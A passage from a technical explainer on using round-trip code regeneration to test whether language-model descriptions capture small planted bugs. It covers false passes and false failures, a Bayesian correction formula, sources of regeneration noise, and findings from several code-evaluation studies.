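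Only 66.5% of the new tests passed. More than 99% of the failed tests would have passed on the original program, which the model had not seen in that session. One program counted the different strings in its input, and the researchers changed its loop to ignore the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected 10, but the changed program gave 9.

This looks like the same mistake as describing `heap[-1]` as the smallest item, but the 66.5% probably overstates the problem. Harmless edits, such as adding an empty `else` branch, also reduced the pass rate, to 79%. Some drop was likely anyway, because Haroon and colleagues kept only programs that passed every test the first time. The 79% is also hard to reconcile with the 99% figure, because a test that fails after a harmless edit should usually fail on the original program too.

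Other recent work suggests that familiarity still matters. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested how well models predict a program's output after small changes to the input or rewrites that preserved the program's behaviour. Most models did slightly worse, but GPT-5.2 did substantially worse.

Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, tested coding agents, which can search and run code as well as read it. Agents built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the editing tasks almost perfectly, often by writing a script. They did worse at moving the logic two classes shared into one place while keeping every difference between the classes, and their accuracy fell as the classes got longer. Follow-up analyses in the paper suggest that the agents relied too much on names and had trouble with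 single-line differences.

The agents in that study were editing code, whereas Khatib and colleagues gave their models only the text of each program. A model with an agent's tools could run `get_min` on a small heap before describing the function, and the output would show that it doesn't return the smallest item.

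## Why can regeneration hide whether a description captured the change?

In a round trip, the unit tests check the program that the regenerator writes, so they test the description only indirectly. A mistake or a lucky guess by the regenerator can make a good description look bad or a bad one look good, which is why Khatib and colleagues decided against the method. The risk is greatest for small changes, because the original and the mutant are so alike that the regenerator could easily write either one.

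One of the bugs that Muennighoff and colleagues planted for HumanEvalFix is a good test case. The correct function checks whether a bank balance, starting at zero, ever becomes negative:

```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance += op
        if balance < 0:        # the mutant has balance == 0
            return True
    return False
```

The mutant returns True if the balance is ever exactly zero after an operation. Here is how the two versions behave on three inputs:

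| Operations | Balance after each one | Original | Mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, −4, 5 | 1, 3, −1, 4 | True | False |
| 1, −1 | 1, 0 | False | True |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 6 | False | False |

The first two are distinguishing inputs. The third can't show which version the regenerator wrote.

Muennighoff and colleagues used this mutant only for the repair task, so the descriptions of it below are invented.

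### Which tests to run

HumanEval's own tests expect the original function's outputs, so a description that misses the change can score higher than one that captures it. Suppose a describer overlooks the change and writes "returns True if the balance ever falls below zero". The regenerator will probably write the original function, which passes every test. If the describer correctly writes "returns True if the balance is ever exactly zero", a regenerator that follows the description will write the mutant, which fails on the input 1, 2, −4, 5.

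Researchers should therefore run the mutant on each input and use its outputs as the expected ones. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the solutions to MBPP+ problems, then ran the changed solutions on the official test inputs to get new expected outputs.

One input that distinguishes the original from the mutant may not be enough. If the regenerator writes `balance <= 0`, the program returns True for the input 1, −1, as the mutant does. It also returns True for the input 1, 2, −4, 5, as the original does, so you need both inputs to show that the program matches neither version.

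Inputs on which the original and the mutant agree can catch other mistakes, but those mistakes may be unrelated to the change. For example, a regenerator might write a program that checks only whether the final balance is zero. This program matches the mutant on all three inputs in the table, but it returns True for an empty list, while the original and the mutant both return False. A test on the empty list would fail a description that had correctly replaced "below zero" with "zero".

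### Four possible outcomes

With the mutant's outputs as the expected ones, there are four possible outcomes:

| Description | Regenerated check | Test result | Is the result right about the description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True if the balance is ever exactly zero" | `balance == 0` | Pass | Yes |
| "True if the balance is ever exactly zero" | `balance < 0` | Fail | No |
| "True if the balance ever falls below zero" | `balance < 0` | Fail | Yes |
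| "True if the balance ever falls below zero" | `balance == 0` | Pass | No |

The second row is a false failure, because the description states the change but the regenerated code doesn't show it. The last row is a false pass, because the code shows a change that the description doesn't state.

A false pass is unlikely when the description is as clear as "falls below zero". It is more likely with a vaguer one such as "returns True if the account runs out of money", which could reasonably lead to `== 0`, `<= 0` or `< 0`. It's also debatable whether this description states the change, and a strict rater would say it doesn't, because it fits the original as well as the mutant. Researchers need to decide how to rate such descriptions before they can count false passes and false failures.

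### Coding errors and vague wording

The simplest cause of regeneration noise is an ordinary coding error. If the regenerator indents `return False` one level too far, the function stops after the first operation and returns False for the operations 1, −1, even if the description was perfect. Such errors mostly cause false failures, since a random mistake is unlikely to reproduce the mutant's behaviour.

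Regenerated code can very often behave differently from the original when the code comes from real projects. In *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe 40 faulty methods from five open-source Python projects, then write ten new versions of each from the descriptions. Even when the prompt asked for precise descriptions, the new version matched the starting code on the tests in only 2% of cases, and about a third of the new versions crashed. The researchers wanted programs that differed, because they use them as mutants. They point out that functions in real projects often depend on other code that the regenerating model may not have access to.

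When a description is vague, the regenerator has to fill in the missing details. Hamidi and colleagues note this about one of their prompts, in which they ask for the general goal of the function "rather than implementation details". In their worked example, a function turns text into a comment by putting `#` in front of it. It also adds a space after the `#`, unless the text starts with a space or one of the characters `!`, `:`, `#`, `'` and `%`. The description didn't specify which punctuation marks to check for, and the regenerated code checked for `-`, `=` and `*`, so it turns `!x` into `# !x` instead of `#!x`.

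The same guess could produce a false pass. Suppose someone makes a mutant by deleting `%` from the original list, and the description again leaves out the punctuation marks. The mutant turns `%x` into `# %x`, and so does the regenerated program, because its list also lacks `%`. A test on `%x` alone would pass even though the description omits the change. Adding a test on `!x` would expose the wrong list, but such tests also add false failures, as the empty list did for `below_zero`.

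### Names and familiar programs

The regenerator sees the name `below_zero` in the function header. If the description reads "exactly zero", it conflicts with the name, and the regenerator may treat it as loose wording for "below zero". A mutant normally keeps the original function's name, so the name consistently biases regeneration towards the original code.

The regenerator may also have memorised the original code. A model that saw HumanEval in training could reproduce the usual solution to `below_zero` from its header. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022) reports an early example from tests of Codex on problems from a programming website. Codex solved a problem that asked for the sum of a set of numbers, but it still wrote code for the sum when the researchers changed the text to ask for the product. It failed on 17 of 20 problems changed in this way, often by giving the solution to the original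 problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on many more problems. For each problem in MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, a harder Python benchmark, they had GPT-5 change one element of the solution's logic and update the problem text to match. GPT-5 could also rename the function if the old name was misleading. Four programmers checked that the new texts described the new solutions. The models then wrote code from the text, which is the second half of a round trip with a description that states the change. These are the pass@1 results for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5:

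| Model | MBPP+, original | MBPP+, changed | BigCodeBench, original | BigCodeBench, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 57.7% | 45.5% | 22.8% | 9.6% |
| 7 billion | 68.5% | 62.7% | 38.0% | 19.7% |
| 32 billion | 75.1% | 77.2% | 44.0% | 27.0% |

The largest model handled the changes to the simple problems well, but its pass rate on BigCodeBench fell by more than a third. Rewording the original problems without changing their meaning caused no drop on MBPP+ and only a small one on BigCodeBench, so new wording can't explain most of the difference.

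The type of change also mattered. On MBPP+, the 14-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5 dropped from 73.3% to 54.7% when the change affected a constraint, such as a threshold or the bound of an inequality. It did slightly better than before when the change reversed the logic, such as from largest to smallest. Changes to a single operator, which would include `<` to `==`, were too rare to report separately.

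These results show that a clear statement of the change isn't always enough, but they are weaker evidence that memory is the reason. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the answers resembled the original solutions, but a correct answer to a changed problem would also look much like the original, since only one element differs. They acknowledge that the models may instead be bad at adapting to changed tasks.

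*Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a full round trip with a mutant. The study used Java versions of the 164 HumanEval functions, each with a planted bug. GPT-4 wrote five descriptions of each faulty function, then five programs from each description and the function header. None of the prompts mentioned a bug. For 100 of the 164 functions, at least one of the 25 programs passed all the original tests.

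Removing a bug is the goal of program repair, but in a test of descriptions it means that the planted change is missing from the regenerated code. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues propose that this happens through "regression toward the mean", because models tend to produce common code and common code is mostly free of bugs. That would bias the noise towards the original program.

The figure of 100 doesn't show how often this happens in a single attempt, because anything from 100 to 2,500 of the 4,100 programs (2% to 61%) could have passed. The study also doesn't show which half of the round trip removed the bug. GPT-4 may have described the function's usual behaviour, in which case a failed test on the mutant's outputs would correctly indicate that the description missed the bug. Or it may have described the bug correctly and then written code without it, in which case the test would wrongly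 count against the description.

### When the description calls the change a bug

The regenerator may also undo the change if a good description calls it a mistake, as about half of GPT-5.2's successful descriptions did. For `below_zero`, a description might say "returns True if the balance equals zero, which is probably a mistake, since the name suggests it should check for a negative balance". A person would learn exactly what the code does from this, but a regenerator told to write "functional code" might well write `balance < 0`.

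This is an inference, because Khatib and colleagues didn't regenerate any code, and Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues don't report how many of their descriptions mentioned a bug. But the effect could be large. If a regenerator corrected every change that GPT-5.2 called a mistake, GPT-5.2's score would drop by roughly half, and models better at spotting bugs would lose the most.

### Correcting for the noise

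If researchers know how often the regenerator makes each kind of error, they can correct the average score. Let s be the share of descriptions that state the change. Let a be the chance that the regenerated code shows the change when the description states it, and b the chance when it doesn't. The false-failure rate is then 1 − a, and the false-pass rate is b. The expected pass rate p is

p = s·a + (1 − s)·b

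This is the same as p = b + s(a − b). Subtracting b and dividing by a − b gives

s = (p − b) / (a − b)

With a perfect regenerator, a is 1 and b is 0, so s equals p. If a and b are equal, the pass rate is the same whatever the descriptions contain, and the formula divides by zero.

Small changes tend to bring a and b closer together. If a description leaves out most of what a function does, the regenerator is unlikely to reproduce it, so b is low. But if the description leaves out only whether a comparison is `<` or `<=`, the regenerator has to write one of them and may get it right by luck. And a is lower if the regenerator tends to revert to the familiar version.

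Correcting the average also magnifies its random error. With n mutants and one regeneration of each, the standard error of the pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). The formula for s divides the pass rate by a − b, so it divides the standard error by a − b as well:

standard error of s = √(p(1 − p)/n) / (a − b)

The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. In both columns there are 150 mutants, and the descriptions state the change 60% of the time.

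| | Reliable regenerator | Noisy regenerator |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Expected pass rate | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Standard error of the pass rate | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Standard error of s | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Chance that the change was stated, after one pass | 96% | 79% |
| Chance that the change was stated, after one failure | 24% | 48% |

The pass rates are about equally precise, but the estimates of s are not. With the noisy regenerator, a 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 34% to 86%, which includes both 49.3% and 85.3%, the results Khatib and colleagues got for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 by reading the descriptions. The noisy regenerator would need about 880 mutants to match the reliable one's precision with 150. These calculations assume that a and b are known exactly, and estimating them would add more error.

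The last row of the table comes from Bayes' rule. A failure happens either because the description stated the change and the code didn't show it, with probability s(1 − a), or because the description didn't state it and the code didn't show it either. The two together have probability 1 − p, so

chance that the change was stated, after a failure = s(1 − a) / (1 − p)

If the test fails, the chance that the description captured the change is 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.24 with the reliable regenerator and 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.62 = 0.48 with the noisy one. Before the test, it was 0.6 in both cases. A failure with the noisy regenerator leaves the chance close to even, so it provides very little evidence about that description.

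### Random variation and bias

Repeating the regeneration helps only with random variation. Suppose the noisy regenerator writes five programs from the same description and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the description stated the change falls from 48% after the first failure to 13% after the fifth.

But a = 0.5 is an average over descriptions. The regenerator might always show the change for half of the descriptions that state it and never for the other half, perhaps because those descriptions use misleading function names or call the change a bug. If b = 0.2 is also an average of descriptions that always pass and descriptions that never do, failures after the first add no information, and the chance that the description states the change stays at 48%.

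Coding slips are mostly random. A misleading name, a well-known original or the word "bug" is more likely to bias the regenerator's output in the same direction each time. Vague wording can cause either random error or bias, because the regenerator may guess differently on each attempt or always make the same guess. Setting the temperature to zero makes the outputs more consistent, but they can still be wrong.

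Using more mutants doesn't remove bias from the average either. For example, a researcher might assume that a is 0.80 and b is 0.05 when they are really 0.50 and 0.20. If the true value of s is 0.6, the expected pass rate is 0.38, which gives an estimate of (0.38 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.44. With more mutants, the estimate would converge on 0.44 instead of 0.6.

### Ranking models and judging one description

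With enough mutants, a benchmark can rank describers correctly even when there is a lot of noise. If a and b are the same for every describer and a is larger than b, the expected pass rate rises with s. With the noisy regenerator, two describers that state the change 60% and 80% of the time have expected pass rates of 38% and 44%. With 150 mutants each, the standard error of the difference is nearly 6 points, so the better describer could easily come second. With 2,000 mutants each, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the ranking would almost certainly be right.

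Someone reviewing a single pull request has only one description, and a larger benchmark doesn't make the result for that description more reliable. If it fails, there is still a 48% chance that it stated the change. Calculating that probability also requires accurate values of a and b, which a ranking doesn't need.

Differences in a between describers can also make the ranking wrong. Suppose one describer states the change 70% of the time but often calls it a bug, so its a is only 0.5. Another states the change 60% of the time in neutral language, and its a is 0.8. If b is 0.05 for both, their expected pass rates are 36.5% and 50%, so the describer that states the change less often ranks higher. Testing more mutants would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

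### Unreliable tests in BACE

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) deals with a similar problem in code generation. A language model writes both the programs and the tests, so when a program fails a test, either one could be wrong. BACE treats each test result as a reading from a "noisy sensor" and uses it to update the estimated probabilities that the program is correct and that the test is valid.

The system assumes that a correct program always passes a valid test. The other three pass rates are settings:

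| Program | Test | Assumed chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | 100% |
| Correct | Broken | 10% |
| Incorrect | Valid | 20% |
| Incorrect | Broken | 25% |

Each program and each model-written test starts with a 20% chance of being right. Passing a model-written test raises a program's chance only to about 23%, and failing one lowers it to about 19%, if the system applies the full update. The system treats the sample inputs and outputs in the problem text as certainly valid, so passing one sample raises the chance from 20% to 56%, and failing one reduces it to zero.

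In a round trip, a pass likewise multiplies the odds that the description stated the change by a/b, which is 16 for the reliable regenerator above and 2.5 for the noisy one. If b were larger than a, a pass would be evidence against the description. Similarly, in BACE with these settings, passing a test that has less than about a 16% chance of being valid lowers the program's chance of being correct.

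In BACE, the noise comes from unreliable tests. In a round trip with a mutant, the expected outputs are right because they come from running the mutant, and the noise comes from generating the program from the description. Failing a test that is certainly valid therefore rules out a program in BACE, but it doesn't rule out the description in a round trip.

When BACE combines evidence from different tests, it also assumes that their results are independent given the program's correctness. To limit repetition, it keeps only one of any set of tests that give the same results on every program. Several regenerations from one description shouldn't be treated as independent evidence either, because a function name that misleads the regenerator once will probably mislead it again.

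Silva and Perera chose the rates for model-written tests by trying different values and checking whether the system converged, not by measuring how often tests mislead. Such rates may be good enough for BACE, which only has to pick the best program from a group. On 80 recent programming problems with GPT-5-Mini, it solved 66.7%, compared with 64.2% for the best competing system, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Rates chosen this way would not be good enough for estimating s, because any error in a or b carries over into the estimate.

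## How large is the regeneration noise?

When researchers repeat the round trip on all of HumanEval, the average score changes by about one point. The result for a single program can change much more, even from failing every test to passing them all. Repeated runs show only this random variation. To detect bias, researchers have to compare the test results with human judgements of the descriptions. The largest such comparisons come from programming courses.

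### Average scores and single functions

Allamanis and colleagues ran their HumanEval experiments ten times, and the round-trip score had a standard deviation of 1.11 points. They attribute this low variance to the regenerator's low temperature. When they raised the temperature, they needed many more programs per description to keep the variance down.

A steady average can hide a lot of variation in the individual functions. Suppose a fresh round trip on function i passes with probability pᵢ. The variance of one result is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0 for a function that always passes or always fails and 0.25 for one that passes half the time. As Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows, the random variation in an average over N independent results is

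variance of the average = (mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

The noise in the average shrinks as N grows, because lucky passes on some functions mostly cancel unlucky failures on others. Allamanis and colleagues tested N = 492 programs in each run, three for each of 164 functions. A standard deviation of 1.11 points therefore implies that the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 492 × 0.0111², or about 0.061. The mean would have this value if 40 of the functions passed or failed like a coin toss and the other 124 always gave the same result. In that case, each coin-toss function would have a 69% chance of getting a different score in a second run.

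The figure of 40 is very rough, because ten runs don't determine a standard deviation precisely. The true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.0 points, or about 20 to 130 coin-toss functions. Wang shows that results for individual questions give a much better estimate than overall scores do. In his simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual questions.

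The 1.11 points also include variation from the describer, which wrote new descriptions for each run. The describer ran at a much higher temperature than the regenerator, so the descriptions may well account for most of the variation. Measuring the regenerator's share would require generating several programs from the same description.

On the other hand, the ten runs all used the same 164 functions, so they don't show how much the score depends on which functions are in the benchmark. Wang calls this data noise, and he calls the variation between a model's answers to the same question prediction noise. For a single result, they add up like this:

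total variance = variance of pᵢ between functions + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

DeepSeekCoder's round-trip score was 40.2%, so the total variance was 0.402 × 0.598, or about 0.240. If its prediction noise was typical, 0.061 of that was random and 0.180 came from differences between functions. Replacing the 164 functions with similar ones would then shift the score by about √(0.180/164), or 3.3 points, while running the benchmark again would shift it by about √(0.061/164), or 1.9 points.

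Data noise matters less when two models are tested on the same problems, because they tend to do badly on the same ones. For two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval, Wang estimates that a difference must be about 8 points to be statistically significant if each model gives one answer per problem. Averaging many answers per problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points, so at least half of the uncertainty comes from variation in the models' answers. Wang's data come from ordinary benchmarks and include no round trips.

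He also compared two temperatures on CRUXEval, which tests how well models understand short programs. The total noise was about the same at 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it was data noise at 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8. Lowering the temperature made the models more consistent on each question without making the overall scores more reliable. If the same is true of regeneration, a low temperature could turn a mistake that the regenerator makes half the time into one that it makes always or never, and repeating the run would no longer reveal the problem.

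### Temperature zero and reworded descriptions

A model at temperature zero should always give the same answer, but hosted models often don't, as with GPT-4o-mini's repeated runs on HumanEval.

Rounding is a common cause. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the total. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1` gives 0.6. A server that handles many requests at once may group them differently each time, which can change the order of the model's calculations. The differences are tiny, but when two continuations are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. A description that doesn't make clear whether to use `<` or `<=` could produce such a near-tie.

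Wang describes both lowering the temperature and fixing the random seed as brittle, because they work only if the model stays exactly the same.

Small differences in wording can have a similar effect. In a 2023 study of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, Mastropaolo and colleagues reworded the descriptions of 892 Java methods without changing their meaning. Copilot wrote different code in about 46% of cases. This is an upper limit on how often the code's behaviour changed, because different code can behave the same way. Copilot has changed a great deal since then, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

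### Grading students' descriptions

Programming teachers often use "Explain in Plain English" questions, which show students a piece of code and ask what it does. Grading the answers by hand is slow. In *Code Generation Based Grading*, Smith and Zilles (2023) had GPT-4 write a function from each answer, then ran unit tests on the function. This is the second half of a round trip, with a student writing the description.

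They tried it on 6,380 exam answers to 42 questions from an introductory Python course. Teaching assistants had already graded the answers, so Smith and Zilles could compare the two sets of grades. They tried three rules for passing an answer:

| Rule | Agreement with human graders (κ) |
|---|---|
| One program at temperature 0 passes | 0.58 |
| At least three of five programs at temperature 0.5 pass | 0.58 |
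| At least one of five programs at temperature 0.5 passes | 0.57 |

Smith and Zilles call this moderate agreement. Most of the disagreement was probably systematic rather than caused by random slips by GPT-4. A majority vote over five programs should have reduced the effect of random slips, but it didn't agree with the human graders noticeably better than a single program did.

In most of the disagreements, the program passed but the graders had marked the answer wrong, often because they required more than accuracy. An answer also had to be unambiguous and describe the code's general purpose instead of going through it line by line. For a function that returns `sum(lst)/len(lst)`, students lost the mark if they wrote that it divides the sum of the list by its length instead of saying that it finds the average. GPT-4 turned that answer into correct code. If only accuracy matters, the test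 gave the right result, so a κ of 0.58 probably understates how well the method detects inaccurate descriptions.

Smith and Zilles show the two error rates in a bar chart but don't give exact numbers. For the simplest functions, they report that the method rarely failed an answer the graders had accepted but often passed one they had rejected.

In one of their examples, the function returns `x % 2 == 0`, which is True for even numbers. They call the answer "True if modulo of x by 2 is 1 false otherwise" functionally correct, but it has a 1 where it should have a 0, so it describes odd numbers. If GPT-4 really wrote code for even numbers from that answer, this is a false pass of the kind that matters for mutants. A misprint in the paper seems more likely, because the prompt named the function `studentCode` and gave GPT-4 no hint that the code was about even numbers.

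*Evaluating Large Language Model Code Generation as an Autograding Mechanism* (Smith and Zilles, 2024), a two-page version of the study, suggests using the method on longer code and limiting the length of answers, which would push students towards summaries. It also states that a prompt at temperature zero always produces the same response, which isn't reliably true of hosted models. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025) likewise says the method can't distinguish a line-by-line account from a deeper explanation.

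*Evaluating AI models for Autograding Explain in Plain English Questions* (2025) later compared automatic graders on 3,064 answers to 17 questions. Most of them, including simple statistical models and GPT-4, were 86–88% accurate. Grading by code generation was again slightly more lenient than the other methods. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the errors were false passes and how many were false failures.

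*Explaining Code with a Purpose* (Denny, Prather and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about accuracy because it separates wrong answers from correct but overly detailed ones. Students in a first-year course with 889 people enrolled could try each of eight short C functions up to 20 times. Every function was named `foo`, so the name couldn't help or mislead the regenerator. Two researchers then classified 200 randomly chosen answers for each function, and agreed well (κ = 0.79) on the functions they both classified.

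| Type of answer | Result of the tests |
|---|---|
| Contains a misconception or is incomplete | Almost always failed |
| Correct, but describes the code piece by piece | Passed more often than not |
| Copies or recites the code | Passed more often than not |
| Correct summary of the purpose | Nearly always passed |

False passes were rare for these functions, but false failures were fairly common when a correct answer described the code piece by piece. Denny and colleagues suggest that such answers may be ambiguous or leave out details. A human grader might overlook these flaws, but a model given the same answer can generate plausible code that does the wrong thing. In the error formula, b was close to 0, and a depended on how the student wrote the description.

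Most of the misconceptions were probably larger than a swapped comparator. But two of the four functions in the first lab session depended on a small detail. One adds the numbers from a to b, including both ends, and the other returns the position of the last zero in a list. Students averaged 2.0 and 2.2 attempts on these, compared with about 1.4 for counting even numbers or adding positive ones. Either the students were more likely to leave out the detail or the model was more likely to ignore it, and the number of attempts can't show which.

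### Whole files

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) used the round trip on whole files, and the results were far less stable. It used eleven files from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Gemini 3.5 Flash described each file and then, in a separate step, regenerated it from the description. In the second step, the model also had the layout of the surrounding package and a list of the names that the new file had to define. Both steps ran at temperature zero.

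The fidelity score is the share of the file's original tests that the new version passes. The hosted model didn't always give the same output, so each file was run three times. Density is the length of the description divided by the length of the code, both measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

| File | Lines of code | Density | Fidelity (mean ± standard deviation) |
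|---|---|---|---|
| contains | 48 | 1.57 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| point | 1,376 | 0.56 | 0.67 ± 0.09 |
| unitsystem | 205 | 1.22 | 0.63 ± 0.19 |
| unitsystem_v2 | 205 | 1.30 | 0.61 ± 0.54 |
| homomorphisms | 549 | 0.94 | 0.33 ± 0.00 |
| ast | 1,869 | 0.39 | 0.18 ± 0.32 |
| lambdify | 1,402 | 0.27 | 0.11 ± 0.19 |
| symbol | 925 | 0.41 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| pycode | 642 | 0.43 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| gamma_matrices | 716 | 0.29 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
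| rings | 2,470 | 0.22 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The mean is 0.32. The most unstable file, unitsystem_v2, scored 0.61 ± 0.54. With three runs and scores between 0 and 1, one run must have scored about 0, another about 0.84 and the third about 1. Someone who ran the test only once could have concluded that the description was useless or perfect. The score for ast must similarly come from two runs at about 0 and one at about 0.55.

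Given the spreads in the table, the average over all eleven files would vary by about 6 points from one run to the next, compared with 1.11 for HumanEval. More than half of that variance comes from unitsystem_v2. The HumanEval average is steadier partly because it covers 492 programs, so no single program affects it much.

Whole files can also fail in a way that short functions usually don't. Other parts of SymPy import many of these files, so one syntax error, or one import of a name that doesn't exist, can stop all the tests from running. The regenerated file then scores zero even if the rest is correct. Arman and Molybog report that this was the main cause of zero scores. Such an error could easily hide a small change, because the tests never get to run a distinguishing input.

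Two open-weight models tried as regenerators scored zero on every file because their code contained made-up imports. With such a regenerator, a and b are both zero, so the scores can't be used to judge descriptions.

Files scored better when their descriptions were longer relative to their code, with a correlation of 0.88 between this density and fidelity. Arman and Molybog conclude that the describer compressed the larger files too much and lost details that the regenerator needed. But the files with dense descriptions were mostly short, and short files are easier to write, so file length could also explain the correlation.

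### How much was the description's fault?

The mean of 0.32 may reflect some poor descriptions as well as regeneration noise. Arman and Molybog produced some evidence on this when they improved the describer's prompt and left the regenerator unchanged.

They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the prompt repeatedly and kept each version that raised the score, which was the average fidelity it led to minus a small penalty for long descriptions. The original prompt asked for each function's inputs, outputs and edge cases. The final one also asked for every import, the exact value of every constant, exact function headers, and the conditions for every return value and error.

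Fidelity reached 1.0 on the three files used to develop the prompt and rose from 0.5 to 1.0 on two other files. The second result is weak because a single file going from 0 to 1 would produce it, and unitsystem_v2 made that change between runs with the same prompt.

In a larger test on the same eleven SymPy files, Gemini 3.5 Flash got a bug report and had to write the whole file with the bug fixed, without seeing the original code. It passed an average of 8% of the tests with the report alone, 21% when it also had a description from the original prompt, and 71% when the description came from the improved prompt instead. The model probably couldn't reproduce many of these files from memory, since it passed so few tests with the report alone.

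Of the four files that had scored zero in the round trip, gamma_matrices and symbol scored 1.00 with the improved descriptions, and pycode scored 0.95. The bug reports can't explain this, because all three files scored zero with the report alone. The model was evidently able to write these files, so most of the original failures probably came from missing details in the descriptions. The improved descriptions didn't help much with rings (0.09), lambdify (0.10) or homomorphisms (0.22).

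Documentation written for ordinary readers did badly in the round trip. Arman and Molybog tested OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation for coding agents, on three files. Code regenerated from its documentation scored 0, 0.67 and 0, compared with 0.73, 1.00 and 0.85 for code regenerated from their own descriptions. In one case the documentation left out a private helper function that the tests import directly, so no tests could run. Most readers would never need to know about that function, and omitting it doesn't make the documentation inaccurate.

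The improved descriptions stopped helping when the agent could read the code. The table shows how many bugs or other reported issues the agents resolved. The short descriptions had about 80 words.

| Agent and tasks | Tasks | Report only | With short description | With full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, changes to several files | 43 | 14 | not tested | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Django | 15 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
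| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Django tasks from SWE-ContextBench | 32 | 15 | 16 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, SWE-ContextBench Lite | 58 | 33 | 29 | not tested |

None of the descriptions produced a clear gain. The largest comparison found a difference of four tasks, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Arman and Molybog explain that a description good enough to rebuild a file mostly repeats what is already in the file, and that a long description may lead the agent to rewrite code it should only patch.

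They also argue that their experiment could have detected a real benefit, because the agent resolved 15 of 29 tasks with notes from similar past tasks and 14 without them. But this difference of one task is no better evidence than the difference between 16 and 15 in the table, which they treat as no effect. In the largest comparison, the agent produced three fewer solutions with the same kind of notes than with the report alone. The experiments rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

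### Changes made by coding agents

*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) applies regeneration to code changes that developers at a company made by talking to a coding agent. A model reads the conversation and the finished change and writes a specification, a detailed description of what the change must do. A second agent then makes the change again from the old code and the specification, without seeing the conversation or the original change.

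The new version gets a score out of 6:

score = 3 × (share of tests passed) + 2 × (share of conditions met) + (1 if a model judges the whole change to be right)

The tests come from the original session, and the system can adapt them to minor differences such as a renamed function. The conditions are specific statements about behaviour that a model extracts from the conversation, the code and the developer's own summary, but not from the specification.

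The average score over 72 coding sessions was 5.06, and it rose to 5.74 after the system revised the weaker specifications and tried again. The same conditions applied to the revised specifications, so some of the increase may come from fitting them to the grading. The regenerated versions often differed considerably in how they performed the task.

These scores are much higher than the 0.32 for SymPy files, but the two studies differ in many ways. The second agent in *AfterVibe* could explore the existing code, and the specifications included the facts it couldn't have found there. The score also gives partial credit for conditions and includes a model's assessment.

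One of their examples includes the kind of detail that a small mutant changes. A cleanup program was supposed to skip a customer only when two lists were both empty. The specification stated this condition, and the program regenerated from it behaved correctly. The developer's summary left the condition out, and the program regenerated from the summary skipped the customer when either list was empty. The specification's program scored 6 and the summary's scored 0.5.

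Most of that gap arose because the summary also omitted a change to the build settings, so the second program didn't compile and none of its tests could run. The missing rule about the lists accounted for only one of the twelve conditions, or 0.17 points. A specification could therefore score 5.8 out of 6 and still get a comparator wrong.

### Evidence on small changes

The repeated HumanEval runs and the SymPy scores measure how often a model rebuilds a program well enough to pass its tests, but not how often it preserves a particular comparator or constant. Arman and Molybog also ran some smaller experiments that relate more closely to small changes.

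In one experiment, a model had to return the values of five settings, such as `max_retries = 5`, that appeared only in the description. When the description gave one, three or five of the values, the model got exactly that many right. A harder version had 28 settings with confusingly similar names and checked ten of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash got all ten right in four out of four attempts, and two smaller models did so in eight out of eight, even when the settings were surrounded by long filler text. When a description explained the settings without giving their exact names, every attempt failed.

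For these constants, a was close to 1 and b was close to 0. But the model only had to look up the values and had no reason to expect different ones, whereas it would have one with the mutant of `below_zero`.

Another experiment included some of that conflict. The starting code was an access-control system with a function that applies the first rule matching a request. The description said that rules with higher priority should come first, and that at equal priority a rule denying access should override one allowing it. The model had to add a new function that worked this way. Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, failed all three times without the description and succeeded all three times with it. Two other programs gave the same result. The model therefore followed the description even though the existing code did something else. All three programs were short, and Arman and Molybog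 wrote the descriptions to state the rule clearly.

None of these studies measured regeneration noise on mutants. That would require human-checked descriptions of mutants, so that a and b could be counted separately. The closest figures for a are the pass rates Zhang and colleagues measured on their changed problems. Some of the failures were ordinary coding mistakes in programs that may have included the change, so the true values of a could be higher. The study gives no estimate of b because none of the descriptions tested left the change out.

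## How can the change be measured with less noise?

Researchers can make regeneration more reliable, or they can check the description without regenerating the program. The examples below again use `below_zero` and its mutant, in which `balance < 0` has become `balance == 0`.

### Two controls

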